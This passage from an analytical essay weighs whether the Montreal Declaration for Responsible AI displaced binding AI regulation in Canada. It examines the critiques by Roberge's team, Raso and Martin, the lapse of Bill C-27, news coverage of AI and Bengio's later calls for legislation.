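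Hardly anything could disprove Martin's theory. He regards liberal ethics as the form of criticism that the system permits, so an ethicist who criticises the industry confirms the theory as much as one who praises it. Awkwardly for him, one of his own footnotes reports that Jocelyn Maclure, the philosopher he presents as too trusting of Montreal's AI researchers, became less optimistic about Mila in 2020, when it was developing a Covid-19 tracing app. Ottawa turned the app down even though several ethicists had advised on it.

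### From shared interests to effects

The overlapping posts and money show that a fairly small group shared an interest in giving Montreal's AI a good name, but not what would have happened without the Declaration. The order of events counts against the strongest version of the claim. By Senneville-Robert's own chronology, IVADO won a C$93.6 million grant in September 2016 and Ottawa announced its national AI strategy in March 2017. Google Brain, Microsoft, Facebook and DeepMind had also chosen Montreal before the November 2017 forum that produced the first draft, so the Declaration can't have attracted any of them. Roberge and Senneville report in their conference paper that Ontario had still not adopted the comparable Toronto Declaration in 2020, yet Toronto also became an AI hub.

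Legitimacy might still have helped keep the money coming or made later criticism easier to dismiss. This is closer to what Roberge and colleagues argue, but harder to test. The best evidence would be records of a minister, official or investor citing the Declaration when making a decision, or surveys of public trust before and after it. Montréal International's brochures show that the people promoting the city expected the Declaration to help, but not that it changed anyone's decision.

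The team's studies do not independently confirm one another, since Roberge co-authored all six works that EspaceINRS lists under Senneville's name. The chapter and the thesis together draw on fewer than 30 interviews, and their sharpest passages come from a handful of critics. Martin worked separately from the team, but he drew on philosophy, press reports and official web pages, and reports no interviews of his own.

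## Has AI ethics taken the place of regulation, and what does Roberge ask for instead?

Roberge and his co-authors also think that AI ethics hindered legislation. In the chapter, they write that "an idea of self-regulation" taints everything to do with AI ethics and turns into a "loose, sickly effort to not legislate". They are referring to both the Declaration and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed ethics body. They borrow the phrase "an escape from regulation" from Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and human rights, who used it to describe the use of ethical commitments to avoid binding law.

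According to a footnote, the suspicion arises because calls for "ethical AI" from people in the industry often coincide with campaigns against "overly coercive" rules. That is a fair reason to distrust a company's ethics code, but a university team wrote the Declaration, and Roberge and colleagues don't name any law that its drafters opposed.

Wagner himself didn't think the phrase fitted the Montreal Declaration. He was criticizing ethical frameworks with no clear institutions behind them, and in 2019 he told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that he "explicitly wouldn't include the Montreal declaration" because he didn't consider it a good example. He may have been polite to his hosts, and inventing the phrase doesn't make him the final judge of where it applies. But he also gave the committee four criteria for serious ethics: external participation,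 external oversight, transparent decision-making and a non-arbitrary list of standards.

### The Declaration by Wagner's criteria

The Declaration does well on participation because its team held public workshops, whereas companies usually write their codes of ethics themselves. Raso (2024), a law professor at McGill, complains in *Responsible AI* that the public record leaves out exactly who took part, what they discussed and how far they could dissent. She overstates this, because the team's reports do describe the discussions, including dissent. She has a better point about the experts. The team had nobody from race studies, disability studies, media studies, or science and technology studies, fields that have long criticised technology. Bengio had nonetheless written that "all forms of expertise were included".

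The Declaration fails on external oversight because nobody can rule on a breach. Engineers and lawyers also work under broadly worded principles, as Raso points out, but they need a licence, and officials can investigate complaints and impose penalties. The observatory doesn't fill this gap. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues note that it produces research and doesn't present itself as a safeguard against AI's harmful effects. This failure matters most for Roberge's argument, since self-regulation differs from regulation mainly in that no outside body has power over the people it covers.

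The team was fairly transparent about its decisions. It published its methods, workshop results and recommendations, so readers can compare the participants' proposals with the final text. But signatories have no duty to report how they apply the principles.

The standards aren't arbitrary, since the team revised them after the consultation. Raso still finds some of the wording alarming. One clause allows AI to cause "ill-being" if this achieves a "superior well-being", and she reasonably asks who decides. She also argues that Principle 6.2 covers only domination based on power, wealth or knowledge, so hierarchies of race or gender "appear perfectly acceptable". But Principle 6.1 rules out systems that create or reinforce discrimination, including on ethnic and sexual grounds.

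### Ethics first, law later

Wagner added that ethics doesn't substitute for fundamental rights, and the drafters agreed with him. Bengio wanted the principles to become the basis of new laws, and wrote in 2018 that governments would have to force businesses to use techniques that reduce discrimination by algorithms. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Dilhac said his team hoped to turn the principles into industrial standards and human rights for a digital society.

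Dilhac also proposed that Canada first establish ethical principles and then develop standards, regulations and legislation. Yet he urged the country to act before its digital infrastructure was complete, after which it would have "little or no leeway". These recommendations conflict if time is short, because months of workshops on principles delay regulation while companies go on building. Roberge and colleagues don't make this argument, but if the Declaration held up the law, delay is a more plausible explanation than a deliberate attempt to escape regulation.

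Bengio has kept asking for legislation. He told a London audience that governments must regulate to make AI developers more open about how they manage risk, according to Hersey (2025) in *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*. He suggested the European Union's AI Act as a possible model. Mila and UNESCO also published *Missing Links in AI Governance*, which World Press Freedom Canada describes as a call to regulate AI.

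### What happened to Canada's AI law

When Roberge and colleagues wrote the chapter, Canada had no AI statute. The federal government proposed one in 2022, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics later heard witnesses on how Canada should regulate AI, including on 26 November 2025 (*Evidence*, 2025). Its study was still under way on 26 January 2026 (*Témoignages*, 2026), more than seven years after the Declaration's launch.

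Canada did have some rules in those years. The Treasury Board, which sets the rules for federal administration, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making and keeps revising it. Raso reports that departments are "slowly but steadily" completing the impact assessments for their algorithms. Quebec's privacy regulator also kept its existing powers. But in 2023 the province's economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, was still saying only that the province should consider guidelines because AI was spreading.

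Canada got AI ethics but no general AI law, as Roberge and colleagues would have predicted. However, the evidence that ethics prevented the law is poor. The government introduced its bill after the Declaration, and the Declaration's best-known drafter supported the bill. Critics attacked it for their own reasons, for instance that it hastily imitated the European approach and might make Canadian AI less competitive. The European Union published voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019 and still adopted its AI Act in 2024.

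Better evidence that AI ethics has taken the place of regulation would be a minister who shelved a draft law because the Declaration existed, or a company that cited its signature when lobbying against Bill C-27. Roberge and his colleagues give no such example, and they couldn't have given one about C-27, which came after their chapter.

For *Sciences et dissonances*, Chartier-Edwards and colleagues on Roberge's team interviewed 19 researchers by video in the summer of 2023, for one to three hours each. About 63 per cent worked in science and engineering, and the rest mostly in the social sciences and humanities. Most wanted a clear regulatory framework, but several disliked the one in the bill. One thought that the federal innovation department was "not the right place" to write or enforce such a law, because its main concern is commercialisation. Others would have given more of the work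 to existing bodies such as the Competition Bureau and the Privacy Commissioner.

Several of the critics' interviewees also worried that industry, Bengio and the Toronto deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were pressing for the bill to be adopted quickly. They preferred a slower process and a stronger law. Bengio, the Declaration's most famous drafter, was thus asking for binding law sooner than they wanted it. Their objections to the bill may have been sound, but they couldn't know in 2023 that it would lapse and leave the voluntary texts in place.

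The interviewees were not a neutral sample. The team invited 89 people and got few replies from Mila or the Vector Institute, its counterpart in Toronto. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues suspect that those who agreed to interviews of an hour or more already had worries or grievances about Canadian AI research.

### Raso on ethics that resembles law

Raso has a subtler account of how ethics can displace law. She draws on documents, interviews and fieldwork at AI events, and treats "responsible AI" as a movement that resembles public law, the law that governs how the state deals with people. The Declaration came out of a public consultation. It sets out broad principles and includes an instruction to interpret them together, as judges do with a constitution.

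But the movement often replaces legal terms with softer ones. Its supporters ask for "transparency" where public law imposes duties of notice and access to information, and for "explainable" decisions where it requires reasons. Suppose a welfare office uses software to refuse a woman's claim for benefits. The explanation might be that the system gave most weight to her reported income. Reasons would have to justify the refusal in her case, and she could challenge them. The Declaration does better than much of the movement on this point. It says that decisions should be justifiable in the same form that people would demand of a human decision-maker, which Raso finds similar to Canadian administrative law.

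Raso finds that some governments have issued statements that resemble the movement's in structure and rhetoric, and that the office of Quebec's chief scientist has relied on the Declaration. On her account, ethics could weaken a law without stopping it if legislators adopt its language. Researchers could test this by comparing bills with earlier ethical texts, which is much easier than proving that the Declaration prevented a law. Raso doesn't make that comparison for Bill C-27.

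She also objects that the Declaration treats AI's harms as future risks, when governments already use algorithms to make decisions about people. She cites growing concern that Canadian immigration authorities use facial recognition to undermine the refugee status of migrants from East Africa. Treating harms as always in the future allows regulation to be delayed indefinitely. The workshop scenarios set in 2025 support her reading, although participants at some tables discussed courts and predictive policing, where officials in several countries already used such tools.

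Raso wrote about the Declaration as a legal scholar because hardly any other legal scholars had. Her search for published articles on it found five from the humanities and social sciences, one from computer science and none by legal scholars. She also relies on Roberge's 2020 article for part of her case, so her agreement with him is only partly independent.

### How newspapers cooled the argument

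Governments feel more pressure to legislate when people argue about a technology in public. Roberge later studied why Canadian newspapers carried so little of that argument, working with Guillaume Dandurand and Fenwick McKelvey, a specialist in technology policy at Concordia University. The title of their paper, *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), refers to the process by which news coverage cools disputes over a technology's merits. They interviewed French- and English-speaking journalists and analysed articles from five major newspapers using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They found that journalists' everyday dealings with experts, entrepreneurs and governments helped to build and promote Canada's AI ecosystem.

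Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, in *Entraîner l'actualité*, give figures from the same project for 2012 to 2021. Nearly 45 per cent of the French-language coverage ran in the business pages. Business, the economy and AI funding accounted for 2,526 articles, and possible uses of AI for 2,010. The newspapers reported controversies, such as the scandals over the facial recognition company Clearview AI, but these soon faded from the news. French and English newspapers hardly differed, except that the French ones mentioned Bengio more often and the English ones mentioned Hinton more often.

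*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), an article for general readers, reports nearly 500 mentions of Bengio in 344 articles. The most-cited critic of AI, the physicist Stephen Hawking, had 71. One journalist asked the researchers who could be better to talk about AI than someone who makes it.

From the counts we can learn whom journalists quoted or wrote about, but very little about what those people said. Bengio was already airing his worries about AI in 2018, so a mention of him isn't necessarily good publicity for AI. Blottiere (2023), in an INRS thesis that uses the project's 14 interviews with journalists, describes early stories about a coming revolution and later ones about failures, as concrete results didn't appear.

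The connection with legislation is even weaker. *Freezing out* contrasts calm newspaper coverage with the controversy in research and policy debates, which suggests that policymakers heard the arguments anyway. The newspaper data also end in 2021, the year before Bill C-27 was introduced.

### Bengio's turn to catastrophic risk

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Dandurand and colleagues responded in April that coverage of the letter overshadowed well-documented harms such as racism, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. They argued that it also divided AI into a bad kind that nobody can control and a good, "responsible" kind. They wrote that the responsible kind had so far consisted of "vague, voluntary and toothless principles" and that ethical AI was often a marketing ploy.

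They may be right about the coverage, but the letter is a poor example of voluntary ethics because it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop by themselves. Bengio's concerns are also broader than the loss of control over AI. TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio* also lists large-scale social harms and malicious uses among the extreme risks in his research.

Most of the researchers in *Sciences et dissonances* were sceptical about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. Some suspected that the people warning of it wanted money or influence, though one thought that Bengio and Hinton meant well. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues point out that Quebec gave Mila C$21 million for socially beneficial AI 22 days after Bengio backed the pause. That is very little time for fears about AI to have influenced the grant, and they offer no evidence that the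 two events were connected.

One interviewee thought the real danger came from AI being less clever than people assume. That was a reasonable worry about the chatbots of 2023, which made up facts that users believed. But it is now a poor reason to dismiss the larger risks, because AI systems have since become far more capable.

### What Roberge asks for

Roberge and his co-authors spend much more time on what is wrong than on what should replace it. They want checks and balances and regulators who stay at arm's length from the industry, but they don't say which body should do this, what powers it should have or who should pay for it. The chapter doesn't propose an arm's-length rule, but such a rule would presumably make Bengio, for example, choose between directing Mila and co-chairing the council that advises the federal government on AI, roles he has held at the same time.

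In their 2020 article, Roberge, Senneville and Morin come closer to demanding something of legislators. In a passage that Raso quotes, they object that the Declaration avoids the question of "whether certain surveillance technologies should be made illegal". They don't name the technologies, but a parliament could answer that question with a law, and some American cities have done so by banning police use of facial recognition.

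They also want the public to debate arrangements such as dual affiliation. *Sciences et dissonances* shows how hard it would be to agree on what form that debate should take. One researcher saw no need to consult the public on AI, and was glad that nobody had consulted him on human cloning. Another wanted a consortium of companies, universities, governments, hospitals and community organisations. A third wanted to start with the people whom AI systems harm first, including Black women and trans people. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues favour a plurality of voices, but they don't say who would choose the participants or what should happen when citizens and experts disagree. The Declaration's workshops already brought many of these groups together, but the participants' demand for binding law led only to a recommendation.

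Some interviewees support the request for more social science. One said that sociologists should be "front and center" on the teams that advise regulators. Others complained that computer scientists see social scientists as people who help a technology win public acceptance, which is the role Roberge fears ethics already plays. So adding sociologists to a committee wouldn't be enough if the committee's job was to make a product acceptable.

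The chapter ends with a call for "Critical AI Studies", a research field that would examine who gains money and power from AI and how. This is a programme for scholars and offers little that legislators could enact. Others have since taken up the name, including McKelvey et al. (2024), who edited a journal issue on publicity and the public as key concepts for the field's future.

Raso's proposals are more practical. She wants to treat an AI system as an infrastructure of software, databases, workers and institutions, and to set separate duties for each part. That could mean audits throughout a system's life, documents that describe the data behind it, and training for front-line staff. She also wants the people who write ethical principles to invite their critics to take part and contest the draft.

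Roberge's most specific requests concern journalism. Dandurand and colleagues make five recommendations to newsrooms:

- invest in technology journalism and look beyond the business angle;
- separate what AI has done from what people expect it to do;
- follow the public money that goes into AI research;
- interview fewer computer scientists and more critics;
- have reporters work with data teams.

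An editor could check most of these within a year by counting the AI stories that quoted only computer scientists and those that looked into a public grant. The first would cost money, and the team itself says Canada's traditional media are in crisis.
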